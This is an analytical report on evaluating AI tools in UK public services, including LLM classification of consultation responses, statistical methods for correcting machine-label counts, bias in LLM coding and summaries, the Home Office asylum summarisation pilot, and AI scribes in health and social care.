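Consult's first live test was a Scottish Government consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures such as fillers. Six reviewers divided the replies among themselves and saw each one beside the themes Consult had assigned, which they could change. The evaluation was therefore not blind, like CAT's live pilots. Makinson and colleagues report an F1 of 0.76 and say that reviewers changed nothing in 60% of replies. The score is well below CAT's 0.93 in a similar test, which shows that people do correct a machine's labels when they disagree with enough of them. A blind test might still have given a lower score.

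The reviewers added themes 1,671 times and removed them 763 times. i.AI argues that these changes hardly affected the ranking of themes, which it considers more important to policy than exact counts. But in i.AI's own example, the second question, Consult counted 318 replies for theme A and 277 for theme B. After review, A had 250 and B had 329, so Consult had put the wrong theme first. On four of the other five questions, at least one theme moved four or five places.

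Consult was also bad at recognising when a reply did not fit the list. It used the label "Other", meant for points that no theme covered, 47 times, compared with 793 after the reviewers' corrections. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had recorded someone with an unlisted argument as having given none. Some of the 793 were not missing themes, because reviewers also used "Other" for general negative comments, and sometimes by mistake when a suitable theme existed.

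Reviewers later felt that most of the missing themes had been on Consult's long list, which the tool condensed before staff approved the themes. Staff could see both lists, but their review seems to have failed to restore the themes that the tool had dropped. They found approving the themes hard work, partly because they believed that the list had to be perfect and that they could not change it later. Afterwards they said that they should have altered it less. Staff could avoid this problem by trying the draft list on a few hundred replies before approving it, and i.AI has suggested something similar.

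The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) describes a larger test, on a consultation about reforming disability benefits. In all, 125 people reviewed labels on 87,738 replies. In the main phase, reviewers left Consult's labels unchanged on 73% of replies, and the F1 score was 0.816. The score was almost the same for respondents who reported a disability (0.819) as for those who did not (0.815).

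i.AI compares the 0.816 with an F1 of 0.710 between two reviewers and concludes that Consult agreed with people more than they agreed with each other. But the figures come from different phases of the work. The reviewers' agreement with each other comes from an early phase, after which policy experts gave more feedback on the themes. Consult's score comes from the later phase. If clearer themes made labelling easier, two reviewers would probably have agreed more in the later phase too.

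Consult's scores on replies collected through a campaign website differed widely between phases. In the early phase, Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored about 0.48 against each other. In the later phase, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. i.AI takes this to mean that the tool may surpass the usual agreement between people, but Consult scored slightly lower than the reviewers in the early phase, the only one that measured both on the same replies.

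### What 22 hours of checking covered

Consult's best-known use was for the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The government announced in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts had needed 22 hours to check the results.

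At the Scottish median of 23 seconds, checking 50,000 replies would take 1,150,000 seconds, or about 319 hours. The true figure would probably be higher, because a median gives no extra weight to replies that take a long time to check, and almost a quarter of the Scottish ones took a minute or more. The 23 seconds also covers only one answer to one question, whereas someone responding to the Commission could answer several of its 73 questions. Hundreds of hours is a realistic estimate for a full check. In the main phase of the disability benefits test, reviewers checked 70,738 replies at a median of 19 seconds, which works out to at least 370 hours.

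A reviewer who spent 23 seconds on each answer could check about 3,440 answers in 22 hours, or 7% of 50,000. The announcement doesn't describe the checking, but the Independent Water Commission (2025) says it compared Consult's output with human reviewers' output on "a sample of responses". The experts therefore almost certainly spent the 22 hours checking a sample, although neither document says so directly or gives the sample's size. Checking a sample is sensible, but readers of the announcement could easily have thought experts had checked every label.

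Consult cannot have sorted all 50,114 responses that the Commission received. Of these, 48,345 came through campaigns and 1,769 came through the Commission's website, by email or by post. The Commission used Consult on open-text answers that followed its questionnaire, including answers from two campaign surveys where their questions matched its own. It considered two campaigns separately, with 4,146 responses between them, because they did not follow the questionnaire. Its policy experts separately read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and charities, which had the most detailed evidence.

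The government also announced that Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison is biased towards Consult, because it had two chances to match. Suppose a third group of experts agreed with each of the first two 55% of the time, and with both at once 40% of the time. It would match at least one of them 70% of the time (55 + 55 − 40) without being any better than they were. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other. Consult still did better, by a smaller margin, but anchoring could explain part of that margin if the experts saw Consult's labels before choosing their own.

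### Comparing LLM themes with expert reports

Tests of CAT and Consult compare the tools with people who read the same replies. In *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead examined whether the themes an LLM draws from ordinary people's words resemble those in the expert reports policymakers already use. The topic was AI's effect on the economy.

Their workflow has an LLM pick out relevant quotations, group them into themes and count them. They ran it on about 5.5 million posts from Reddit, a network of online discussion forums, and on 1,058 interviews that a chatbot conducted with American adults from a range of backgrounds. It extracted 122,191 quotations from the Reddit posts. Separately, a researcher read six authoritative reports and listed their themes by hand. The workflow found many of the same themes, as well as concerns specific to particular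 online communities, including some that were only starting to emerge.

The overlap is encouraging, but it doesn't measure recall the way CAT's blind tests did. The expert reports draw on other evidence, so they may include themes that people on Reddit do not discuss. A theme that appears only in the LLM's list may be a concern that experts have overlooked, or a product of poor sorting. Someone has to go back to the quotations to tell which. Two researchers checked three quotations for every theme to make sure that the LLM had not made them up. The standard for relevance was looser, since the team stopped refining the LLM's instructions once a researcher agreed with more than 70% of its choices.

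Liu and colleagues also gave an early version of the tool to 11 policy researchers, who spent 10 to 15 minutes using it on one topic and the same amount of time on another topic with their usual methods. On average, they found two more themes with the tool. Seven of the 11 rated its speed favourably, and all of them thought it would fit into the early stages of their research. They gave data quality the fewest favourable ratings. Several wanted to know the age, sex, race or location of the people quoted, which Reddit does not record, and two worried that the tool would over-represent young people who spend a lot of time online.

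### Theme counts and public opinion

Consultations have the same weakness. People choose to reply, usually because the proposal affects them or somebody asked them to. Labelling every reply correctly would not make the replies representative of people who did not respond.

The Water Commission's responses show how far campaigns can influence a count. About 96% came through campaigns, and 57% through a single joint survey by 38 Degrees and Surfers Against Sewage. If those groups had written to fewer supporters, or another group had written to more, the totals could have looked quite different without anyone changing their mind. The Commission notes where campaign replies greatly increased the number of answers to a question.

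A percentage can also represent very few people. The Commission reported that "nationalisation" was the most common theme in one set of answers, at 19%. Those answers came from 361 people who were asked to choose their top priority for the water system, picked "other" and explained what they meant, so 19% is about 69 people. The figure doesn't show how many people in England and Wales want to nationalise water companies.

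The number of people making a point also doesn't show how good it is. A single engineer who explains why a proposed rule would not work may deserve more attention than a thousand people who dislike it. The Department for Transport recognises this and advises its officials to write "a dominant view was" rather than "47% of respondents felt". i.AI, in contrast, describes the ranking of themes as the main driver of policy recommendations. If officials use rankings that way, a mistake like the one over themes A and B matters more, and so does who mobilised the most respondents. A department that wants to know what share of the public holds a view needs to survey a representative sample.

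## Checking machine labels and correcting the counts

Suppose 35,000 people reply to a council's consultation on a new bus lane, and an LLM labels 4,200 of the replies (12%) as mentioning disabled parking. Before publishing that percentage, the council needs to know how many of those labels are wrong and how many relevant replies the model missed. Staff can estimate both by labelling a random sample of replies themselves without seeing the model's labels. They then compare their labels with the model's, overall and for groups whose replies the model may misread, and use the differences to correct the percentage and calculate its margin of error.

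### Working back from the machine's error rates

The simplest correction uses two rates. Sensitivity is another name for recall, so here it is the share of replies about disabled parking that the machine labels. Specificity is the share of all other replies that the machine correctly leaves unlabelled. The machine's total is made up of the true cases it finds and the other replies it labels by mistake:

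machine share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (machine share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the true share is 0.02 ÷ 0.70, or about 3%, so about 1,000 people mentioned disabled parking. The machine found 800 of them and wrongly labelled 3,400 of the other 34,000 replies as mentioning it. It labelled about 90% of all replies correctly, but its count was about four times the true number.

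Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. When the thing being counted is rare, a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the specificity were 0.92 instead of 0.90, the corrected share would be 5.6%, and if it were 0.88, the share would be zero. A sample of 1,000 replies can only estimate specificity to within about two percentage points, so it cannot rule out 0.88 or 0.92.

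The council also cannot reuse error rates from another consultation, because accuracy can vary widely between questions, as CAT's did.

### Drawing and coding the sample

A computer should randomly pick which replies staff code, drawing from the full set. If staff code the first 1,000 to arrive, they may get mostly replies from one campaign, and the model's errors on those may not resemble its errors on the rest. In *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, a guide to the statistical methods described below, Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) list random selection as a core assumption. When the chance that a record had a human code depended on the answer itself, every method they tried gave biased results, including using the human codes alone.

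The sample must also be new to the model. Song and colleagues describe using the same records to train a model and to correct its results as double-dipping. They show with data on house prices that this makes the margin of error too small, because the model does unusually well on records it has already seen. A council that uses an LLM may not train anything, but it can make a similar mistake by rewording its instructions until the model does well on 200 coded replies and then using those 200 to measure the model's errors. It should use one set of replies to improve the instructions and another to check the labels.

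The model also has to label every reply. If it cannot read handwritten letters, the council should transcribe them or count them separately, because leaving them out changes whose views the percentage describes.

One person needs about 17 hours to code 1,000 replies at a minute each. Coders can use the same sample for every theme on the list, as long as they look for all of them.

### Adding the human corrections to the machine's count

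Staff can also correct the count without calculating sensitivity or specificity. Suppose they code 1,000 random replies and get results in line with the error rates above. A reply scores 1 if it mentions disabled parking and 0 if it does not. The last column shows the human score minus the machine's.

| Staff | Machine | Replies | Human minus machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions parking | Labelled | 23 | 0 |
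| Mentions parking | Not labelled | 6 | +1 |
| Does not mention it | Labelled | 97 | −1 |
| Does not mention it | Not labelled | 874 | 0 |

The differences add up to −91, so the machine overstates the share by an average of 9.1 percentage points. Subtracting this from the machine's estimate of 12% for all 35,000 replies gives a corrected share of 2.9%.

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which takes the machine's average over all records and adds the average human-minus-machine difference from the random sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) showed that this method gives valid confidence intervals without any assumptions about how the model works. A bad model makes the interval wider but doesn't bias the estimate.

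How much wider can be worked out from the standard error, which measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true share because of which replies happened to be in the sample. If staff ignored the machine and used only their own codes, they would estimate 29 in 1,000, also 2.9%, with a standard error of

√(0.029 × 0.971 ÷ 1,000) = 0.0053, or about 0.5 percentage points

For the corrected machine count, the standard error depends on how much the differences vary. The machine was wrong about 103 of the 1,000 replies, and its average error was 0.091, so the standard error is

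√((0.103 − 0.091²) ÷ 1,000) = 0.0097, or about 1 percentage point

The council would therefore get a more precise figure from the human codes alone. Their 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors either way, would run from about 1.9% to 3.9%, compared with 1% to 4.8% for the corrected machine count. The machine's labels make the estimate less precise because the machine made 103 mistakes in detecting something that appears in only 29 replies.

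Machine labels are much more useful when they are accurate and the theme is common. If 40% of replies mentioned traffic, and the machine had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the corrected count would have a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the human codes alone. Staff would have to code roughly 3,400 replies to match that precision without the machine.

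The council may not know in advance which of these situations it is in. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this by letting the data decide how much weight the machine gets:

corrected share = human share in sample + λ × (machine share in all replies − machine share in sample)

Setting λ (lambda) to 1 gives the basic method, and setting it to 0 ignores the machine's labels. The method estimates the λ between 0 and 1 that gives the smallest standard error. This λ is higher when the machine's labels track the human codes closely. For disabled parking, the best λ is about 0.18. The standard error then falls slightly, from 0.53 points with the human codes alone to 0.49, about as much as if staff had coded another 150 replies. With a large enough sample, the tuned estimate should essentially never be less precise than one based on the human codes alone.

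*From Narratives to Numbers* (2024) applies this approach in public health, where researchers often have to determine causes of death from relatives' accounts because no doctor certified the deaths. It extends the tuned method to several categories, so that researchers can correct the figures for all causes of death together.

Departments that already bootstrap confidence intervals, as the Department for Transport does with CAT, could adapt their method. *A Note on the Prediction-Powered Bootstrap* (2024) describes a version that redraws the human-coded sample as well as the machine-labelled replies and recalculates the correction each time, so the interval also reflects uncertainty about the machine's errors.

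None of these methods fixes individual labels. After the correction, the council knows that about 3% of replies mention disabled parking, but an official who opens the 4,200 labelled replies to look for quotations will still find that four out of five are about something else.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

A single correction for the whole consultation can hide errors that affect some people more than others. Suppose 10% of replies complain about bus fares, both from people writing in their first language and from those writing in their second. The machine has a specificity of 0.98 for both groups, but a sensitivity of 0.90 for the first and 0.60 for the second. It would label 10.8% of first-language replies and 7.8% of second-language replies as complaints about fares. An official could conclude that fares matter less to the second group, when the only difference is how accurately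 the machine labels their replies.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, found errors of this kind when LLMs coded interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts about parents' hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the 2,407 interviews (Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao, 2023 preprint). The researchers had three LLMs, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, apply 19 of the sociologists' codes to machine translations of the interviews. They then tested whether the models' errors were related to characteristics such as refugee status, sex, education and income.

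For many of the codes, the models' errors differed between groups of parents. The sociologists' coding showed that refugees were more likely than hosts to have low educational ambitions for their child, but GPT-3.5's coding did not. It instead suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons, which the sociologists' coding did not support. The models also applied most codes too often, and overused some much more than others. Secular hopes, such as living with dignity, came up about 1.2 times as often as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as often in GPT-3.5's.

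The researchers also trained small models on the sociologists' codes alone. These had an average F1 of 0.54, compared with 0.41 for GPT-3.5, and their errors were related to the speakers' characteristics for only one of the 19 codes. Ashwin and colleagues argue that, since people have to code some interviews anyway to find out whether an LLM is biased, it may be better to train a small model on those codes. This makes sense for a large archive that researchers will use for years, but it is harder for a consultation that closes in March and needs a report by May. A small model would also have few examples of rare themes to learn from, and staff would need to code a separate sample, not used in training, to check it.

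GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 are old models. Newer ones may mislabel fewer of these interviews, but a higher average score would not show whether the remaining errors fall equally on refugees and hosts. The Department for Transport tested CAT across demographic groups, but the test was too small to show whether errors in analysing consultations fall equally on those groups.

A simple random sample often has the same problem. If 5% of the 35,000 replies come from people writing in their second language, a sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of their replies, and perhaps five of those will mention fares, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. The council can instead draw 300 replies at random from the 1,750 by second-language writers and 700 from the other 33,250. This gives it enough from each group to look for differences, but it can no longer take a plain average, because second-language writers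 make up 30% of the sample and only 5% of all replies.

Design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), can handle such a sample. Like prediction-powered inference, it adds the human-minus-machine differences to the machine's average, but it weights each difference by the number of replies it stands for. In this sample, each second-language reply stands for about six and every other reply for about 48. Staff can choose any groups to sample more heavily, provided they know every reply's chance of selection and none is zero. In tests on 18 labelling tasks, the method had little bias, and its confidence intervals contained the right answer about as often as they should.

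### How the choice of model changes the findings

Officials often want to compare groups, for example to see whether businesses object to a proposal more than residents do. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often LLM labels lead to the wrong answer in such comparisons. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, using several wordings of the instructions for each task, and produced 13 million labels.

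Researchers ran the same statistical test on human labels and on LLM labels for each of 2,361 comparisons, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They counted the result from the LLM labels as wrong if it showed a difference where the human labels showed none, missed a difference the human labels showed, or reversed its direction.

GPT-4o, the most reliable model tested, found a difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. When the human labels did show one, GPT-4o missed it in 32% of cases and reversed its direction in 4%. Averaging the error rates for the two kinds of case gives an overall rate of 31%. The smallest models were wrong about half the time, hardly better than random labels. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o, although the gains from larger models were already shrinking in this test.

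A good F1 score offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some labels with an F1 of 0.93 still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. A comparison between two groups can be skewed if the model makes more errors on one group than the other, and an overall F1 score does not measure that difference.

Anyone who wanted a particular result could usually get it by choosing the right combination of model and instructions. In 94% of the comparisons where the human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a statistically significant one. Where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed it in 68% of cases. An official could do this unintentionally by trying several models and keeping the one whose results look sensible, because results that match expectations tend to look sensible. Baumann and colleagues recommend choosing the model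 and instructions in advance and reporting every combination tried. A council could write down its choice before it sees any counts, then repeat the analysis with a second model and publish both results.

Careful wording of the instructions did little to prevent errors on average. The style and detail of the instructions together accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, while the task accounted for 21%. All the factors the researchers studied explained only about 15% of the total variation, so a team would find it hard to predict which of its conclusions were wrong.

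Human labels alone often gave better results than LLM labels, even after correction. With 100 human labels and no machine labels, researchers would have reported a false difference about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% when they used uncorrected LLM labels. Correcting the LLM labels also reduced false differences, but it made researchers miss many more real ones. With 1,000 human labels, using those alone led to fewer wrong conclusions on average than any method that also used an LLM.

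The promise of the tuned method applies to large samples, so this result does not necessarily contradict it, although one of the two corrections that Baumann and colleagues tested did include tuning. With few human codes, the estimate of how much to trust the machine is unreliable, which may explain part of the gap. The test also concerned differences between groups, which are harder to estimate than a single percentage for everyone. A council should calculate the human-only figure as well, and publish the corrected machine figure only if its interval is clearly narrower.

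Baumann and colleagues treated human labels as correct when identifying wrong conclusions, and they removed texts on which the human coders disagreed. This is reasonable for testing models, but a council cannot remove ambiguous replies from its consultation. If it left them out of the sample, it would overstate the machine's accuracy. The council also cannot assume that a theme is safe to automate just because its staff agree about it. Baumann and colleagues found no link between how well people agreed on a task and how often LLM labels led to wrong conclusions.

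### When models and people read a reply differently

*When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) compared four models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,260 public comments about an American rule on which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. The models labelled each comment as supporting or opposing the rule and identified its main argument. On a sample of 150 comments that the researchers had coded, the models identified support or opposition correctly 91% to 96% of the time. But when the models used free-text labels for the main argument, all four labels matched for only 1.4% of comments, even after the researchers grouped labels with similar meanings.

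Najera and colleagues then gave the models a list of 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up for these comments. All four models now agreed on 29.9% of comments, and their accuracy on the main argument ranged from 41% to 70%. Mistral Medium scored best on support or opposition when it used its own words, but worst on the main argument when it used the list. An agency that checked only whether a model could tell supporters from opponents could therefore get a poor account of their reasons.

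Some of this disagreement comes from asking for a single main argument. A convenience store worker wrote that customers also want hot food and that fixed stock requirements would leave fresh produce to spoil. One model labelled this a burden on small stores and another labelled it inventory waste, and both labels are fair. CAT and Consult let a reply have several themes, so they could record both points. The accuracy scores also depend on the team's own reading of 150 comments, and the researchers say other coders might have read them differently.

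Najera and colleagues suggest keeping every model's label and having people read the comments on which the models disagree. Even with the list of categories, that would mean reading 883 of the 1,260 comments. An agency short of staff could start with the 266 on which the models chose three or more different themes or disagreed about support. It would still need a random sample to correct its counts, because models can agree on a wrong label, and errors on disputed comments are a poor guide to errors on the rest.

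In a smaller test, a person labelled 40 of the comments before seeing any of the models' labels and could then revise her own. She changed 21. In 12 of these, her new label used an idea that one of the models had already raised, and in the other nine it used a new idea. In one case, a model's quotation persuaded her that her label had been too narrow. Showing people the models' labels can therefore improve their work as well as bias it towards those labels. A council can save the labels staff make before seeing the models' for measuring errors, and let staff revise a copy for the report.

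Human coders also disagree with each other. Suppose a second member of staff codes the same 1,000 replies about the bus lane. The first coder found 29 that mentioned disabled parking and the second finds 41, with 22 in common. They agree on 974 replies and their kappa is 0.62, which many researchers would accept, but one puts the share at 2.9% and the other at 4.1%. The correction methods treat the human codes as the truth, so they can only move the machine's count towards what a particular coder would have found. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* warns that its method is sensitive to errors in those codes, and the Department for Transport says that variation between coders makes a perfect accuracy score effectively unachievable in many cases.

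The two coders should first discuss the replies they coded differently. Some differences will be slips, such as missing a sentence at the end of a long reply. Others will come from a vague definition. If one coder counted "my mother can't walk from the car park" and the other did not, they can decide whether the theme covers people without a disabled parking permit. After changing the definition, they should test it by separately coding a new sample, because they have already agreed on the answers for the old one.

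Some differences will remain because the reply supports both readings. The council should correct the count once with each coder's codes and publish both figures, in this case about 3% and 4%. Asking a senior colleague to choose would replace two reasonable readings with one and make the result look more certain than it is. If the council needs a single number, it can count each disputed reply as half, which gives 3.5%. The confidence interval around that figure would account for chance in which replies were sampled but not for the choice of coders, so the council should still report how far apart the coders were. If two careful people cannot agree even roughly on how many replies contain a theme, the council should describe the argument in its report and leave out the percentage.

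## Summarising one person's file

An error in a summary of one person's file can directly affect a decision about that person, because a social worker, doctor or asylum caseworker may read the summary just before deciding. By contrast, a council counting replies about disabled parking needs only the total to be right, and it can correct that total without fixing any individual label.

What a summary should include also depends on who will read it. A housing officer needs to know that the person can't climb stairs, and a nurse needs to know who gives the insulin. An evaluator can count the false statements in a summary, but can't count the omissions until someone has decided which facts the reader needed.

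### How one missing sentence changes a decision

Suppose a social worker writes this note after a visit:

> 4 March. Mr Doyle, 81, has lived alone since his wife died in January. He says he is managing. The kitchen is clean and there is food in the fridge. His daughter Karen comes every evening to give him his insulin, as he can't see the numbers on the pen. A neighbour has twice seen him in the road in his pyjamas. Mr Doyle says he was putting the bins out. Karen goes into hospital on 18 March and expects to be away for six weeks. He doesn't want carers in the house.

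An LLM condenses it for her supervisor, who decides which cases need attention first:

> Mr Doyle, 81, recently lost his wife and lives alone. He is managing well and keeps a clean home. His daughter visits daily to give him his insulin. She has twice seen him outside in his pyjamas. He wears an alarm pendant and declines home care.

The summary has four kinds of error:

| Error | Example | Could the supervisor catch it from the summary alone? |
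|---|---|---|
| Invention: a statement with no basis in the file | The alarm pendant | Only if it conflicts with something she already knows |
| Omission: a fact the reader needed is missing | Karen's six weeks in hospital | No, unless she happens to ask about it |
| Distortion of tone: the emphasis or certainty changes | "Is managing well" for "says he is managing" | No, because she needs the original wording |
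| Wrong attribution: a real fact attached to the wrong person or date | Karen, not the neighbour, seeing him in the road | Only if the mistake makes the account look odd |

The supervisor books a routine review for June after reading that Mr Doyle's daughter gives him his insulin every day. From 18 March, nobody comes to give it. If someone had corrected the other three errors, the supervisor would probably still have chosen June. If the summary had included Karen's hospital stay, the supervisor would have arranged for a nurse to visit from the 18th.

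If those three errors were corrected, every sentence in the summary would match the note, so the supervisor could check them all and still miss the problem. The sentence about Karen's daily visits makes the supervisor less likely to look for it, because it seems to settle who gives the insulin.

### The Home Office's asylum pilot

The UK Home Office uses an LLM to summarise transcripts of asylum interviews, which can exceed 50 pages. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a pilot in two decision-making units over two eight-week periods in 2024. The tool was available to 60 decision-makers in the first period and 45 in the second, with 15 in the comparison group each time. The decision-makers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

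Decision-makers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes (32%) faster on average. This implies that a review took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 minutes with one. The times are self-reported. The Home Office chose the units because they were available, so the saving could differ elsewhere.

Technical specialists reviewed all the summaries before decision-makers saw any, and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore tested the tool with an extra safeguard, and the 23 minutes doesn't appear to include the specialists' time. The published 9% figure also combines false statements with omissions, which need different checks.

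The Home Office found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. Its quality assessors reviewed a sample of decisions and upheld a similar proportion in both groups. But the evaluation doesn't give the sample size, so readers can't tell how large a difference the assessors could have missed. None of the 11 decision-makers interviewed thought the summaries had influenced their decisions, but they could not know what they would have decided without them.

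The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. That survey had just 26 respondents, so this is about six people. Only 42% felt the summary gave them the right amount of information, though 77% said it helped them understand the case quickly.

The tool went into operation on 27 April 2026. *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a Home Office minister's written answer to Parliament, states that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. If they do, they have a chance to notice what a summary left out. The time saved may come from not having to reread a transcript when they return to a case, or from skimming the transcript, which would weaken the safeguard. The pilot did not show which.

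In *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing that calls for the Home Office to suspend the tool, Alsherif and Deen (2026) object that caseworkers don't have to check its output against the source. Reading the transcript is a weaker check than comparing it with the summary, because someone who has just read a summary may look mainly for the points in it. Alsherif and Deen also say that the Home Office does not tell applicants about the tool or let them correct its summaries. This removes a useful check, since applicants are the most likely to notice that part of their story is missing. In October 2026, the Home Office said that it planned to publish updated results, according to UA.News' *ORG says AI is being secretly used by the UK Home Office*.

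### Swapping the gender in care notes

Omissions can also affect some groups more than others. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) tested this without having to decide what a correct summary would contain. The study began with 617 notes of 200 to 500 words that social workers in a London council had written about older people's needs. Rickman used Meta's Llama 3 to make a second version of each note in which only the person's gender changed, so Mrs Smith became Mr Smith, with the same illnesses and flat. Rickman left out notes that would no longer make sense, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

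Four models then summarised both versions of every note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Any consistent difference between the men's and women's summaries had to come from the model, because the notes were otherwise the same.

Llama 3 showed no significant differences between men and women. Google's Gemma, released in the same year, used about 5% more words on physical health for men (15,065 compared with 14,391) and about 8% more on mental health. It described men as having "complex" needs or histories more often, and 18 of the 19 people it called "disabled" were men. In one pair of summaries, the man had been in hospital with delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman had "subsequent health complications". The examples are more striking than the averages, but Rickman chose them to illustrate the pattern, so the word counts are better evidence of its size.

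If a condition appears only in the man's summary, the model could have left it out of the woman's or invented it for the man. To find out which, Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases of a model adding a term that was not in the note. Most of the gap therefore came from omissions in the women's summaries. The search covered only medical terms, so it doesn't measure how often the models invented other things, such as Mr Doyle's pendant.

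Rickman argues that such summaries could lead councils to give women less care, but the study did not test how care managers would respond to them. The models were small and dated from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. The contrast between Llama 3 and Gemma suggests that a council shouldn't assume one model is fair because another was.

A council can repeat the test on its own notes before buying a tool, without needing human summaries for comparison. But the test finds only omissions that depend on gender, so a model that left a broken neck out of both Mr and Mrs Smith's summaries would pass.

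### Notes written from a recording

Social workers and doctors increasingly use AI scribes, also called ambient voice technology, which record a conversation, transcribe it and draft a note or letter. About 40% of GPs in the UK have said they use them, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences*. A supervisor who doubts a summary of a file can check it against the file. But if the organisation has deleted the recording and transcript of a conversation, the AI's note may be the only record of it, so an omission can be permanent.

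The person checking the note has an advantage over the asylum caseworker's supervisor, or anyone else new to a file, because they were at the appointment. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check the note before adding it to a patient's record. A doctor who does this straight after the appointment may well remember a symptom that the note lacks, but she may have forgotten it by the end of a day with 25 patients.

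The time savings public bodies expect leave little time for a fuller check. The Ministry of Justice has given an AI scribe to every probation officer in England and Wales, and Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* quotes a claim that trials saved 25,000 hours across more than 150,000 meetings. That is an average of at most ten minutes per meeting. Replaying a half-hour meeting to check the note would take an officer at least three times as long.

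A study of social work by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, found that people understood this check in very different ways. The study drew on 39 interviews across 17 councils, according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks to people*. Many social workers welcomed the time saved, but the Institute called councils' approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch". The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the study's finding that social workers take full responsibility for the notes but differ significantly in how reliable they think the tools are and what they understand "human in the loop" to mean. The interviews can't show how often the notes are wrong, but they suggest that councils with the same rule about checking could check notes very differently.

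Notes written by people have gaps too. In *Making Visible, Making Invisible*, Joung, Nam and colleagues gave an AI scribe to four social workers in South Korea for two weeks, who reported that it picked up information they had missed during interviews. A fair test would compare both kinds of note with the recording. AI scribes and people may also miss different things. The Edinburgh researchers reviewed 27 articles and found that AI scribes can miss gestures, facial expressions and emotional state. For example, if a patient says "fine" while close to tears, an accurate transcript contains only the word "fine". The researchers also found that AI scribes' summaries tend to favour clinical information over patients' own accounts of their illness.

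Evaluations have paid more attention to time. GOSH DRIVE's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study across several NHS services, compared clinicians before and after they began using a scribe. At five of the sites, observers timed how long each session lasted and how much of it the clinician spent directly with the patient. The study also surveyed patients and clinicians. These measures are worthwhile, but a note can still omit an allergy even if the session was shorter and the patient was satisfied.

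Some patients have found errors in their own records. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* quotes Healthwatch England, the patients' watchdog, warning that inaccuracies may remain if the patient doesn't catch them. Patients can often spot a wrong diagnosis if they see the note, but they may not recognise a wrong dose.

England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) is investigating the use of these tools in acute hospital care for adults. It announced the investigation on 6 August 2026, according to *AI Scribes in the NHS* by the law firm Bird & Bird. HSSIB is examining how the tools have harmed or could harm patients, what risks they carry and who is accountable for their safety. According to its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, adoption is accelerating before anyone fully understands the safety implications,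 and the routes for reporting AI-related incidents may be too immature to reveal new risks. If so, a low number of reported incidents is little reassurance. HSSIB expects to report in summer 2027, and its *News, events and blog* page listed no findings on the technology as of mid-November 2026.

### What each check costs

Linking each claim to its source gives the reader the quickest way to check a summary. The Home Office left such references out of its pilot to keep the tool simple, and some decision-makers said this was why they saved little time. If a summary made 40 claims and each took 15 seconds to compare with the transcript, the check would take ten of the 23 minutes saved. In Mr Doyle's case, links would show that the mention of the pendant has no source and that the neighbour saw him in the road. The supervisor could also use them to find the change from "says he is managing",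 but only by comparing the wording.

The supervisor would not find Karen's hospital stay by following the links. For a short note, the software could shade the passages that no claim links to, and the supervisor could read only those. This would not help much with a 400-page file, because nearly all of it would be shaded.

Staff have to read some files in full to find out how often summaries omit something important. They should read each file and write down the facts that the decision requires before seeing the summary, so that it doesn't influence what they look for. Suppose an office produces 1,000 summaries a month and each saves 23 minutes, for a total of about 383 hours. At 72 minutes per transcript, reading 50 chosen at random would take 60 hours, about 16% of the time saved, and reading 200 would take 240 hours, about 63%.

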